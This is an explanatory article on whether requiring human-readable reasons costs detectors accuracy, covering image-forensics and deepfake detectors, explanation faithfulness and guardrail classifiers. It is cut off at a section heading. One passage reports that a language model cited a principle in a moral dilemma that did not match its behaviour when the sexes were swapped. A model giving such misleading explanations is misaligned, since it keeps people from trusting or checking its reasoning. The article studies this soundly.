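# Does Requiring Human-Readable Reasons Make a Detector Less Accurate?

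## Named cues, unnamed cues and how a detector is scored

A detector is a system, person or animal that sorts cases into two classes, such as real and fake or honest and deceptive. Examples include image-forensics software, a radiologist, an eyewitness at a line-up and a sniffer dog. Engineers call a detector that watches an AI system a monitor. People who have to act on a detector's verdict usually want reasons in ordinary language, so that they can check or contest it. Requiring those reasons might make the detector less accurate or more robust, or it might only add an explanation that played no part in the decision.

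Suppose two programs examine the same portrait. One flags it as fake and outputs "the hand has six fingers". The other outputs the number 0.97, computed from statistical traces in the pixels. A person can check the first output by counting the fingers but can't confirm the 0.97 by looking at the portrait, even if the second program is right more often.

### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any property of the input that a detector's verdict depends on. The sixth finger is a named cue because people can describe it in words and check it. The pixel statistic is an unnamed cue because it works, but nobody can yet describe it or check it by eye.

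The best-known demonstration that unnamed cues carry real information comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered ordinary labelled photographs very slightly, just enough for a standard classifier to mistake each one for another class, and then relabelled each photograph with the mistaken class. To a person, the photographs simply looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained on them still did well on normal, correctly labelled test photographs. Nothing visible connected the training photographs to their new labels, so the classifier must have learned from patterns that people cannot see, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

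Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst small change allowed to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. When the team filtered the training images so that mostly robust features remained, ordinary training produced a classifier that resisted attack much better. "Non-robust" and "unnamed" overlap but don't mean the same thing. A visible watermark is easy to name and easy to remove, while an unnamed cue may survive every alteration anyone tries. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether these patterns are real aspects of the world or artifacts. For someone relying on a detector, the practical question is whether the cue will keep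 working elsewhere.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset for an accidental reason and fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. One image classifier recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector identified the hospital each scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. Animals also use shortcuts. Rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour were smelling the paint.

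Some shortcuts, such as grass, metal tokens and the smell of paint, are easy to name. Others, as Geirhos and colleagues note, are high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye. A cue can be sound or a shortcut whether or not it has a name. Names are useful because a person who reads "grass" as the reason for "cow" can object.

### Two measures of accuracy

Most detectors output a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. The AUROC (or AUC) measures performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. It depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use.

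If a website receives a million images a day and 1% are fake, a detector with a 5% false positive rate flags 49,500 genuine images a day, when there are only 10,000 fakes to find. Operators therefore often decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then measure the detector's recall at that fixed false positive rate, which is the share of fakes it catches when, say, only 1% of genuine images are flagged. Requiring reasons can raise a detector's accuracy but lower this recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that written reasoning generally raised accuracy, but in one comparison a safety classifier's recall at 1% false positives was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

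### Three forms of the demand

"Give reasons" can mean three different arrangements. Write X for the input, V for the verdict and T for the text of the reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out two of them as formulas, which in these letters read:

- Verdict-first: V ~ p(V | X), then T ~ p(T | X, V). The detector decides from the input and afterwards writes reasons for what it decided.
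- Reason-first: T ~ p(T | X), then V ~ p(V | X, T). The detector writes its reasons and then decides, with both the input and the text in view.

In the third arrangement, concept-only, the detector first turns the input into a list of named concepts and then computes the verdict from that list alone, V ~ p(V | T).

A verdict-first explanation cannot change the verdict, because the verdict already exists when the writing starts. Training a system to write such explanations can still change its verdicts, because one network learns both jobs. In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues trained systems to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 84.01% without explanations and 83.96% with verdict-first ones, a negligible difference. For the image version of the task, *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) reports that balanced accuracy fell from 72.52%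 to 69.40% for a system that explained after labelling. That loss comes from splitting the training between two goals, not from a limit on what words can express.

Camburu and colleagues also built two systems that computed the label only from their own written explanations. This is the concept-only arrangement with free text in place of a fixed list. Accuracy dropped by a little over two points, to between 81.59% and 81.71%, but the explanations improved. Among the correctly labelled cases in a sample of 100, the verdict-first system gave a correct explanation 34.68% of the time, compared with 64.27% for the better text-only system.

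A reason-first detector falls between the other two. Its verdict can depend on the reasons it has written, but it can also bypass them because it still has the input. Whether it does so has to be measured. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had a reasoning safety classifier rewrite its reasons from scratch and found that only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed. Na takes this as a sign that the reasoning may be largely after the fact. It could also mean that the classifier writes much the same reasons each time, and resampling alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

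A faithful reason is a stated reason that the verdict depended on. Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and convincing the reason looks to a reader. A reason can have either property without the other. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) also distinguishes an explanation that reflects how the model decided from one that the prediction causally depends on. Only the second kind has to come before the prediction, so a reason given after the verdict can still be faithful.

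Nobody can read the true reasons off a large neural network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar cases. The observer, itself a language model, sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts the answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

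gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. Across 18 models, on tasks such as diagnosing heart disease from a patient's profile, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. The explanations therefore contain information about the models' behaviour, but no single explanation should be trusted on its own.

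### What passes through the text

There is a theorem behind the worry that reasons cost accuracy. Let Y be the true label. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how far knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X is irrelevant and one bit if X settles a yes-or-no question that stood at even odds. The data-processing inequality holds that processing cannot add information. If the verdict V depends on the input X only through the text T, then

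I(Y;V) ≤ I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X).

If a detector's verdict depends only on the text of its reasons, it cannot use any cue that the text leaves out. Concept-only detectors meet this condition by construction. A reason-first detector that still consults the input does not, so the text limits its verdict only to the extent that the detector relies on it.

The inequality also puts no limit on what a text can contain. A detector could write "the pixel statistic is 0.97", list every pixel value, or encode its score in a choice of adjectives, and lose no accuracy. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. So using language does not in itself make a detector less accurate. Any loss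 comes from requiring that a person be able to understand and check the text, because that requirement keeps the unnamed cues out.

Xu and colleagues also conclude, however, that processing can make information more usable to a reader with limited computing power, as decryption does. A detector has limited computing power too, so writing out intermediate steps may help it use more of the information already in the input. For this reason, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) calls the information argument against reasoning "real but weak". The theorem sets an upper limit on a detector's performance, and most detectors perform somewhat below their limit.

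### An example with two cues

Suppose a named cue, such as a malformed hand, fires on 60% of fake images and 5% of real ones, while an unnamed cue fires on 90% of fakes and 5% of real images. Suppose also that the two fire independently within each class. A detector that flags an image when either cue fires misses a fake only when neither does, which happens for 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of fakes, so it catches 96%. Its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

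Now someone re-encodes all the files, as websites routinely do, which erases the pixel pattern. The unnamed cue then fires on 5% of the files in each class, so it no longer helps tell the classes apart.

| Rule for flagging | Fakes caught, original files | Fakes caught, re-encoded files | False alarms, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named cue fires | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Unnamed cue fires | 90% | 5% | 5% |
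| Either fires | 96% | 62% | 9.75% |
| Both fire | 54% | 3% | 0.25% |

On the original files, restricting detectors to named cues lowers the share of fakes caught from 90% to 60% at the same 5% false alarm rate. On the re-encoded files, the same restriction protects against false alarms, because the "either" detector catches two more fakes in every hundred than the named cue alone but raises nearly twice as many false alarms. Re-encoding is even worse for an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms. Of these four rules, only "both" meets that limit, and the share of fakes it catches falls from 54% to 3%.

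The inequality explains the reversal. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the two cues together carry 0.71 bits of information about the label and the named cue alone carries 0.28, so using only the named cue loses more than half of the information. After re-encoding, the two cues together also carry 0.28 bits, so using only the named cue loses nothing.

Real detectors show a similar pattern. *Align, Don't Blend* (2025) reports that detectors that rely on pixel artifacts get noticeably worse when someone shrinks an image and enlarges it again, and that detectors that also use the image's meaning hold up better. But the arithmetic example assumes that the named cue is the more durable one. If image generators learned to draw hands correctly, the unnamed cue would be more durable.

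Some evidence suggests that having to explain makes certain shortcuts harder to exploit. Camburu and colleagues gave a system only the second sentence of each pair, which isn't enough to judge how the two sentences relate. It still got 66 of 100 labels right by relying on telltale words. A system given the same partial input produced correct explanations for fewer than 7 of the 100.

### What a fair comparison needs

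A detector that gives reasons should be compared with one that does not but has the same inputs, labels and base model (the network from which training starts). Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could come from differences in size, training data or task. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*. They trained two language models to predict from health records whether a patient would develop dementia within five years, and changed only what the models had to write. Over 504 configurations, the mean AUROC was 0.734 for models that output just the label, 0.604 for those that first wrote a free-form explanation and 0.592 for those that first wrote a stepwise one.

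In a smaller experiment, the team put the label in front of the same explanation text. The two models scored 0.738 and 0.676 with the explanation first, 0.814 and 0.788 with the label first, and 0.782 and 0.771 with the label alone. The scores had therefore dropped because the verdict depended on the explanation, not because the models had learned to write explanations. The earlier numbers alone could have meant that the explanations were poor or that the evidence does not fit into words. Su and colleagues point out that the training explanations came from a model that had been given the outcome, whereas at test time the detector has to write its explanation without it. They also suggest that a medically sensible explanation focuses on risk factors that many healthy people share.

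The result of one such experiment may not hold for other models. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a sentence fits a picture, keeping the instructions the same and changing only the order of answer and explanation. On contradictions, Qwen-VL scored 79.2 on F1, a measure that combines recall with precision, when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. LLaVA, a model of similar size, showed the opposite effect, scoring 62.4 when it explained first and 75.6 when it answered first. The differences shrank to a few points after the models were trained on explanations in both orders.

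A fair comparison also needs new test data from a different source than the training set. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions changed. On a test with the original layout, a detector that used this shortcut would score higher than one prevented from using it, so the restriction would seem only to reduce accuracy.

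The last requirement is to find out where a loss in accuracy comes from. A detector that gives reasons may do worse because its text leaves out cues or because its scores are badly scaled, and these problems need different remedies. If the scores have bunched together but kept their order, a new threshold fixes them. If they have collapsed to 0 and 1, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that recalibration cannot restore the lost information. Written reasoning seems to push scores towards this kind of collapse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that language models that grade other models' answers produce sharper score distributions after reasoning, and that removing the reasoning widens the spread and often improves the grading.

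Routine technical settings can change a detector's score more than requiring an explanation does. In the dementia experiment, changing how the label-only models sampled their output lowered the mean AUROC from about 0.768 to 0.615, a bigger drop than explaining first caused on average. Liang and colleagues also found that models that explained first more often broke the required answer format, so a simple program could not extract the verdict.

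Training a second classifier on the reasons alone can separate the two causes. If it ranks cases about as well as a classifier that has the full input, the reasons contain the cues and the scoring is at fault. Camburu and colleagues ran a version of this check on explanations written by people, and recovered the right label 96.83% of the time. But those people had seen the label before they wrote, whereas a detector has to find the answer itself, so the figure measures only how well a text can convey a known answer.

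## Generated images: pixel statistics and flaws that can be described

A generated image can contain flaws that people can name, such as a six-fingered hand, and patterns in its pixel statistics that have no name. Researchers can make test images that contain only one kind of cue, which is hard to do with X-rays or lies.

### How generators leave traces in pixels

At some stage, most image generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full-size picture. This step, called upsampling, fills in new pixels from their neighbours. Take a row of four values, 10, 14, 12 and 20, and put the average of each adjacent pair between them:

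10, 12, 14, 13, 12, 16, 20

Subtracting the mean of its two neighbours from each inner value gives 0, 1.5, 0, −2.5 and 0. Every second pixel is perfectly predictable from its neighbours, although the row looks unremarkable. After the enlargement, a real generator applies filters learned in training, which blur this regularity but often leave some of it in place.

The same trace shows up in the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. The simplest way to double the resolution of a row of pixels is to insert a zero after every value and then smooth the result. If the original row has the spectrum X(f), where f is the number of cycles per pixel, the row with the zeros has the spectrum X(2f). The spectrum of any row of pixels repeats each time f increases by 1, so X(2f) repeats each time f increases by 1/2. The strong low frequencies around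 f = 0 therefore reappear around f = 1/2, the fastest alternation that pixels can show. A perfect smoothing filter would remove this copy, but the short filters in a generator leave part of it. Three successive doublings can produce patterns that repeat every two, four and eight pixels, which appear as peaks at regular intervals in the spectrum.

Two papers from 2020 established this line of work. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank and colleagues traced grid-like peaks in the spectra of fake images to upsampling. In *CNN-generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now*, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on one generator's output and found that it also worked on images from many others. Both papers studied older generators, mainly generative adversarial networks. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, have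 largely replaced these and leave fainter peaks, according to a review of the field in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Many diffusion models generate a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels, leaving a further trace in every finished picture. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder restores it. One kind of detector looks for this trace by running a suspect image x through an autoencoder and measuring the reconstruction error, the distance between x and decoder(encoder(x)). An image that came out of a similar decoder should change less than a photograph does.

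The method needs no training, but it works well only if the autoencoder resembles the one used to make the fake. Yao and colleagues tested AEROBLADE, a detector of this type, on eleven sets of generated images. Its accuracy averaged 83.5%, ranging from 99.4% for images from DALL·E 3 to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, for images from SDXL.

All these traces are unnamed cues, even though engineers can explain where they come from. They are also easy to lose when an image is shrunk, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. Many models that handle both pictures and text shrink every image before processing it.

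### Which models can learn which cues

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text, so it seems a natural choice for a detector that has to explain its decisions. *Task-Model Alignment* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Align, Don't Blend*) tested whether such a model can also learn pixel traces. It compared Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with seven billion parameters, with DINOv2, a conventional vision model trained on images without text.

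They trained each model on three different sets of real and fake images:

- In the semantic set, the fakes showed impossible scenes. The team degraded the real and fake files heavily in the same way, so that pixel traces would not give the answer away.
- In the pixel set, each fake was a real photograph that had gone through an autoencoder. The two versions had the same content and differed only in their pixel statistics.
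- The mixed set combined the two.

The team then tested the models on fakes from the generator used in training and from generators the models had never seen. The VLM learned to recognise impossible scenes, including those from new generators, but stayed largely insensitive to pixel artifacts even after training on them. DINOv2 learned to detect pixel artifacts and could still do so with new generators, but it was clearly worse than the VLM at recognising impossible scenes. Mixed training weakened each model at the task it was good at and did not make either one good at both.

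Chen and colleagues present these results as learning curves, with no table of scores. In an appendix they repeat the experiment with four more models and sum up all six in words:

| Model | Semantic flaws | Pixel artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | Strong | Weak |
| DINOv2 | Moderate | Strong |
| DINOv3 | Moderate | Strong |
| SigLIP2 | Moderate | Moderate |
| CLIP | Weak | Moderate |
| ResNet-50 | Weak | Weak |

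The VLM seems to lose the information that separates real images from fake ones while converting pixels into its internal representation of the scene. Lacking words for the difference doesn't explain its failure, because correct labels alone should have been enough for it to learn to answer "real" or "fake". Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to pretraining on images paired with text, which rewards a model for representing what a picture shows. That can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP and SigLIP2 also learned from images paired with text and did moderately well on pixel artifacts.

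To measure the two abilities on recent fakes, the team built a benchmark called AIGI-Now from ordinary photographs and their captions. For the pixel subset, they gave each caption unchanged to an image generator, which produced a plausible scene. They then matched the compression of the fakes to that of the photographs so that file format would not reveal which images were fake. For the semantic subset, a language model first rewrote the captions to include something impossible, such as a birthday party in an underwater kitchen. The team then shrank every image, real or fake, to 40% of its size, added noise and blur, compressed it and enlarged it again.

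SAFE, a detector that relies on pixel artifacts without naming them, is much more accurate on some generators than on others. On the pixel subset, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on fake images) was between 98.8% and 99.8% for four of the eight generators and between 49.8% and 51.2% for the other four, so its overall average of 74.8% is not close to its accuracy on any of them. On the semantic subset, it did no better than chance for six of the eight generators, although a person would spot those fakes at once.

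Chen and colleagues' detector, AlignGemini, uses a separate model for each task. They trained a VLM only on impossible scenes and a DINOv2 model only on autoencoder reconstructions, and the system flags an image if either model does. It scored 92.1% on the pixel subset and 93.1% on the semantic subset.

Yao and colleagues later reported higher scores on the same benchmark with LHSDet, a three-branch detector. The first branch examines small patches at full resolution for noise and relations between neighbouring pixels. The second processes a shrunken copy of the whole image. For the third, a separate model generates a caption, and a language model uses the caption and the visual signals to classify the image as real or not. The table compares the two papers' results.

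| Detector | Training | Pixel subset | Semantic subset | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Released version | 74.8% | 57.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| UnivFD | Released version | 53.5% | 52.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| AlignGemini | One set per branch | 92.1% | 93.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| SAFE | Flux Dev images | 52.2% | 68.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| UnivFD | Flux Dev images | 87.8% | 96.9% | Yao and colleagues |
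| AntifakePrompt | Flux Dev images | 85.0% | 96.4% | Yao and colleagues |
| LHSDet | Flux Dev images | 94.3% | 98.1% | Yao and colleagues |

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable. Yao and colleagues trained their detectors on both subsets for one recent generator, Flux Dev, and tested them on eight others, while Chen and colleagues used the released versions of older detectors. Training images matter a great deal. UnivFD, a CLIP-based classifier, went from near chance to 87.8% on the pixel subset.

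AntifakePrompt's 85.0% on the pixel subset does not necessarily contradict the controlled study, even though AntifakePrompt is a VLM. The fakes in that subset are newly generated scenes, which may differ from photographs in lighting, composition or general polish. A VLM could detect those differences without detecting any pixel traces. The autoencoder reconstructions in the controlled study lacked such differences, so they are the better test of whether a model is sensitive to pixel traces.

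### What the pixel branch adds, and what it cannot explain

Chen and colleagues also trained other detectors on the same images as AlignGemini and tested them on five collections of fakes from the internet. The VLM alone averaged 76.6%, up from 70.7% before any training, and the two-branch system averaged 91.8%. The 15-point gap overstates what pixel cues contribute, because the VLM alone was trained on the mixed images, which proved harmful in the controlled study. The gap still suggests that a detector limited to flaws it can describe would miss many fakes.

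Removing parts of LHSDet gives a second estimate. On a set of high-resolution images, Yao and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 96.4% for the full system, 94.3% without the captions and 90.3% without the full-resolution branch. Removing that branch reduced accuracy most on images collected from Reddit, from 93.7% to 77.5%. On Midjourney v6, the hardest generator in the test, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.0% without the captions and to 71.5% without the full-resolution branch. The captions therefore helped as an extra input. One caption, for example, described a bus flying through the air in a traffic jam, which suggests that the image is fake. But LHSDet does not rely on captions alone, so a pixel trace that no caption mentions can still affect the verdict.

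AlignGemini explains only some of its detections. It instructs its VLM to give a short rationale based strictly on semantic or logical evidence, then a verdict. If the VLM flags an underwater kitchen, the user gets a reason that anyone can check. If only the DINOv2 branch flags an image, the system labels it fake, but the only text available is the VLM's rationale for calling it authentic. An operator could at least label such cases "pixel evidence only" to tell users that no checkable reason exists.

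The unexplained branch also needs more upkeep. Chen and colleagues' pixel expert had learned to detect the traces left by one Stable Diffusion autoencoder. Adding a second expert trained on the Flux generators' autoencoder raised accuracy on one Flux model from 87.7% to 92.1%, but the average over the internet collections rose only from 91.8% to 91.9%. Replacing the VLM with a much larger one raised that average to 94.0%, so detectors recognize describable flaws better as general-purpose models improve.

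### The regions people point to and the regions detectors use

A detector could use cues that are hard to put into words but still lie in the parts of the picture that people find suspicious. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, tested this at the Austrian Institute of Technology. They showed 100 people fake images from a set of 52 and asked them to click on one or two points that looked artificial and explain each choice in writing. They then made a map of each image that was brightest where the most people had clicked.

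They then made similar maps for four detectors of their own, which had average F1 scores between 93.8 and 95.9 on known and new image sources. They used 16 explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's output. Some cover a region and record how the output changes. Others calculate how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output.

To compare a human map H with a detector map M, the team used cosine similarity:

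S(H, M) = (sum of H × M over all pixels) / (length of H × length of M)

The length of a map is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The score is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that do not overlap. For two uniform patches of equal size, the score is the fraction of each patch that overlaps the other.

Poletti and colleagues sorted the written explanations into twelve categories and made a separate human map for each. Even with the best combination of detector and explanation method, average similarity to these maps ranged from 0.18 for remarks about unnaturally blurred backgrounds to 0.43 for remarks about famous people behaving out of character. It was 0.29 for perspective, light and reflections, and 0.22 for nonsense writing. When the team pooled the categories into two groups, similarity was 0.47 for remarks about visual quality and 0.46 for remarks about the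 realism of the content.

Part of the rise from pooling is probably a statistical effect, since a map built from a few clicks is patchy and will match almost any other map poorly. The team had also left out generators with obvious fingerprints in their frequency spectrum, because detectors might have relied on those alone. Including those generators would probably have made the match worse.

When a picture contained a person, about 70% of responses pointed to that person, mostly to the face or hands. Similarity was highest for pictures without people. Poletti and colleagues conclude that the detectors use a combination of low-level features and do not single out the concepts that people write about. They therefore expect that training detectors on human explanations will be difficult.

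The explanation methods only estimate what a detector used, and their results did not all match. A low score could therefore reflect a poor map instead of a real difference in cues. But the published figures use the best of 16 methods for each category, so a single bad method cannot account for a low score.

### Correct verdicts with wrong evidence

A detector that must give reasons will give some even when it has relied on a cue that has no name. Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, found that systems built to explain their verdicts often cited lighting or colour when the visible flaws were in geometry, texture or physical plausibility. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Cue Is Evidence*, measured this kind of mismatch in detectors of forged faces using the correct-answer wrong-evidence rate, which is the share of correctly classified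 images for which the detector gives at least one reason the image does not support.

For ten earlier detectors on four collections of real and forged faces, the rate ranged from 35.6% to 71.6%. Detectors that list more reasons have more chances to get one wrong, so the team also kept just one randomly chosen reason per image, which gave the ten detectors average rates between 27.2% and 53.3%. The judge was a separate model, which agreed with the majority of three human judges in 87.4% of cases.

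Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the explanations used in training, which usually come from records of how the forgery was made rather than from the image itself. If the record lists a face swap in the lower face, the training text describes a blending artifact along the jaw, even when the image is too small or too compressed to show one. A model trained on such text learns to report flaws that are not visible in the image. People who inspected samples from the datasets could find the described flaw for 51.6% of the annotated cues in the best dataset and 21.4% in the worst.

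The team's remedy is to check each cue before training on it. They use a "teacher" model that sees both the image and the annotation, and ask how likely the teacher is to produce the cue under different conditions:

- Copying = max(0, log-probability with the cue in the annotation − log-probability with the cue removed).
- Visual sensitivity = max(0, log-probability with the least relevant parts of the image blanked out − log-probability with the most relevant parts blanked out).

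A high copying score means the teacher was only repeating the annotation. A low sensitivity score means the cue did not depend on the relevant part of the picture, so it may only be a phrase that is common in the dataset. The training weight of each cue is exp(−copying / 0.5) × σ((sensitivity − 3.0) / 0.3), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight is large only if the copying score is low and the sensitivity score is high. Human judges found support in the image for 14.7% of the cues with the lowest weights and 86.0% of those with the highest.

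A detector trained this way had a wrong-evidence rate between 21.6% and 27.4% on the four collections, the lowest in the comparison. It writes its evidence before its verdict, and reversing that order raised the rate.

The measure counts a reason as unsupported if the flaw is absent, but also if nobody could verify it at the given resolution or if it is too vague to locate. Zhou and colleagues give "subtle frequency-domain inconsistency" as an example of an unverifiable reason. A detector that truthfully reported an upsampling trace would therefore count as giving wrong evidence. A reason supported by the image may also be unfaithful, since a detector can describe a real flaw that had no influence on its verdict.

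### What the accuracy figures say about a cost

The explainable detectors in this comparison mostly match or beat the accuracy of the three older detectors that output only a score. The best of those three, Forensics Adapter, reached 98.35% on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated face videos, and several explainable detectors did about as well. On each of the other three collections, seven of the ten earlier explainable detectors were more accurate than Forensics Adapter. On DFDC, a large collection with varied recording conditions, the best of the seven reached 93.9%, compared with 85.1% for Forensics Adapter. Only FFAA and VLFFD were less accurate than Forensics Adapter on all four collections.

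These results rule out the claim that a detector that writes reasons must be less accurate than one that does not. They don't show that writing reasons leaves accuracy intact, because the detectors also differ in size. The explainable detectors have between 8 and 13 billion parameters and Forensics Adapter has 151 million, so the larger models might have been even more accurate without writing reasons. The explainable detectors also see the image when they decide, so they can use cues that their text leaves out, and they probably do, since their correct verdicts often come with unsupported reasons.

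Training results support the same conclusion. On Celeb-DF v2, a collection of celebrity face swaps, Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary training on written explanations with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Accuracy was 95.6% with reinforcement learning and 91.2% with ordinary training, so half as many verdicts were wrong. The wrong-evidence rate, the share of reasons that were unsupported, was only slightly lower with reinforcement learning, at 68.2% compared with 71.6%.

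Zhou and colleagues' own detector had the highest accuracy on all four collections and the best-supported reasons, which is evidence that better reasons need not reduce accuracy. But this detector, too, can use the image when it decides, so the result does not show how accurate it would be if its verdict had to rest on those reasons alone.

The detectors also scored high because they had trained on data from the same group of collections. Kuckreja and colleagues tested SIDA, one of the seven, on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 recent fakes, half of them generated from scratch and half edited. It caught 27.9% of the fakes and was right 48.1% of the time overall. Zhou and colleagues had measured 94.6% for SIDA on Celeb-DF v2. The score fell partly because the newer test used whole scenes instead of faces, and partly because the fakes came from newer generators.

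### Flaws that anyone can see

A model that relies on hidden pixel traces has nothing checkable to report, which could excuse some wrong reasons. That excuse doesn't apply to *SALART-VQA*, a benchmark for which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 475 generated images with one obvious flaw each, such as a malformed hand or a broken reflection, and 475 comparison images without that flaw. They asked up to four multiple-choice questions about each image: whether it contains a visible artifact, which part of the scene is affected, which marked box contains the artifact, and which description fits it. Guessing would get all four right once in 250 images, and people got them right almost every time.

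The team tested 20 VLMs current in the spring of 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro detected an artifact in 99.37% of the flawed images but answered all four questions correctly for only 53.26% of them. The next best model, Gemma-4-31B, did so for 33.26%. So for nearly half of the flawed images, Gemini detected an artifact but gave at least one wrong answer about where the flaw was or what it looked like.

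The detection figure is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered "no" for only 50.28% of the ordinary photographs and reported an artifact in the rest. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite noticed fewer flaws (83.37%) but correctly answered "no" for 93.26% of the photographs, which made it the most accurate of the 20 models at detection. It was not the best at giving evidence, however, and got all four answers right for only 32.63% of the flawed images.

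At the other extreme, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the photographs but detected only 4.63% of the flaws. Yet it often picked the right region or description when given specific options. Some models can apparently identify a flaw once someone points to it, but do not report it unprompted.

A wrong answer about the region shows that the model's account of the flaw is unreliable. It does not prove that the model's "yes" depended on the wrong region, because Zhang and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation. They also asked for the description without supplying an image and added an option for saying that the image was missing. GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32.1% of the time and otherwise picked one of the listed descriptions.

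The models had trouble locating and identifying flaws that people see easily, even though the correct description was always among the options. Some of the accuracy that detectors lose when they must give reasons could therefore come from weak perception, which better models may correct, rather than from a limit on what words can express.

### Putting frequency evidence into words

Another approach is to give an unnamed cue a name. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *FOCA*, built a detector of edited images that describes evidence from the frequency spectrum alongside ordinary visual flaws. It splits each image with a wavelet transform, which separates smooth areas from fine detail but keeps track of where the detail is. In the simplest such transform, a block of four pixels with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row gives the diagonal detail value

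(a − b − c + d) / 2.

A flat block and a clean vertical or horizontal edge both give zero. A block with 10 and 20 on top and 20 and 10 below gives −10. Plotting these values for the whole image shows fine texture that is hard to see in the original. An edited region may stand out because its texture differs from the texture around it.

FOCA combines this detail map with the original image and passes both to a language model. To create training explanations, Liu and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude each image with its detail map and had it describe the evidence in both. On the team's own dataset, FOCA was 96.2% accurate, compared with 95.6% for SIDA trained on the same data. SIDA does not receive the frequency information, so adding it produced at most a modest gain.

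FOCA computes its verdict from the internal representation of a special classification marker and learns to write the explanation through a separate training objective, so the design does not make the verdict depend on the explanation. The team graded the explanations by how closely they resembled Claude's reference texts, partly using GPT-4o as a judge. A high grade therefore shows that FOCA writes explanations like those Claude would write about such an image, but not that the frequency evidence they cite is real or that it affected the verdict.

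A detector could also score well on this dataset without finding any edits. All 50,000 real images come from one public collection, ImageNet, and all 50,000 edited ones began as photographs from another, COCO, so a detector could simply tell the two collections apart, for instance by differences in compression.

FOCA's explanations do have one advantage over a bare score. If an explanation says that one region has unusual high-frequency texture, readers can't check this by eye, but anyone with the file can compute the detail map and look at that region. Whether such a statement counts as a reason therefore depends on what the reader can do with it. A forensic examiner could test it in court, while someone looking at the picture on a phone would have to trust it.

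## A deepfake detector trained to explain before it decides

Flaws that people can describe, such as a blurred edge along the jaw, might vary less between datasets than statistical traces in the pixels do. If so, training a detector to describe these flaws could improve its verdicts even if nobody reads the descriptions. Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026) tested this in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* on face swaps, faces altered to copy someone else's expressions, and wholly generated faces.

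### Two encoders and a reward for correct verdicts

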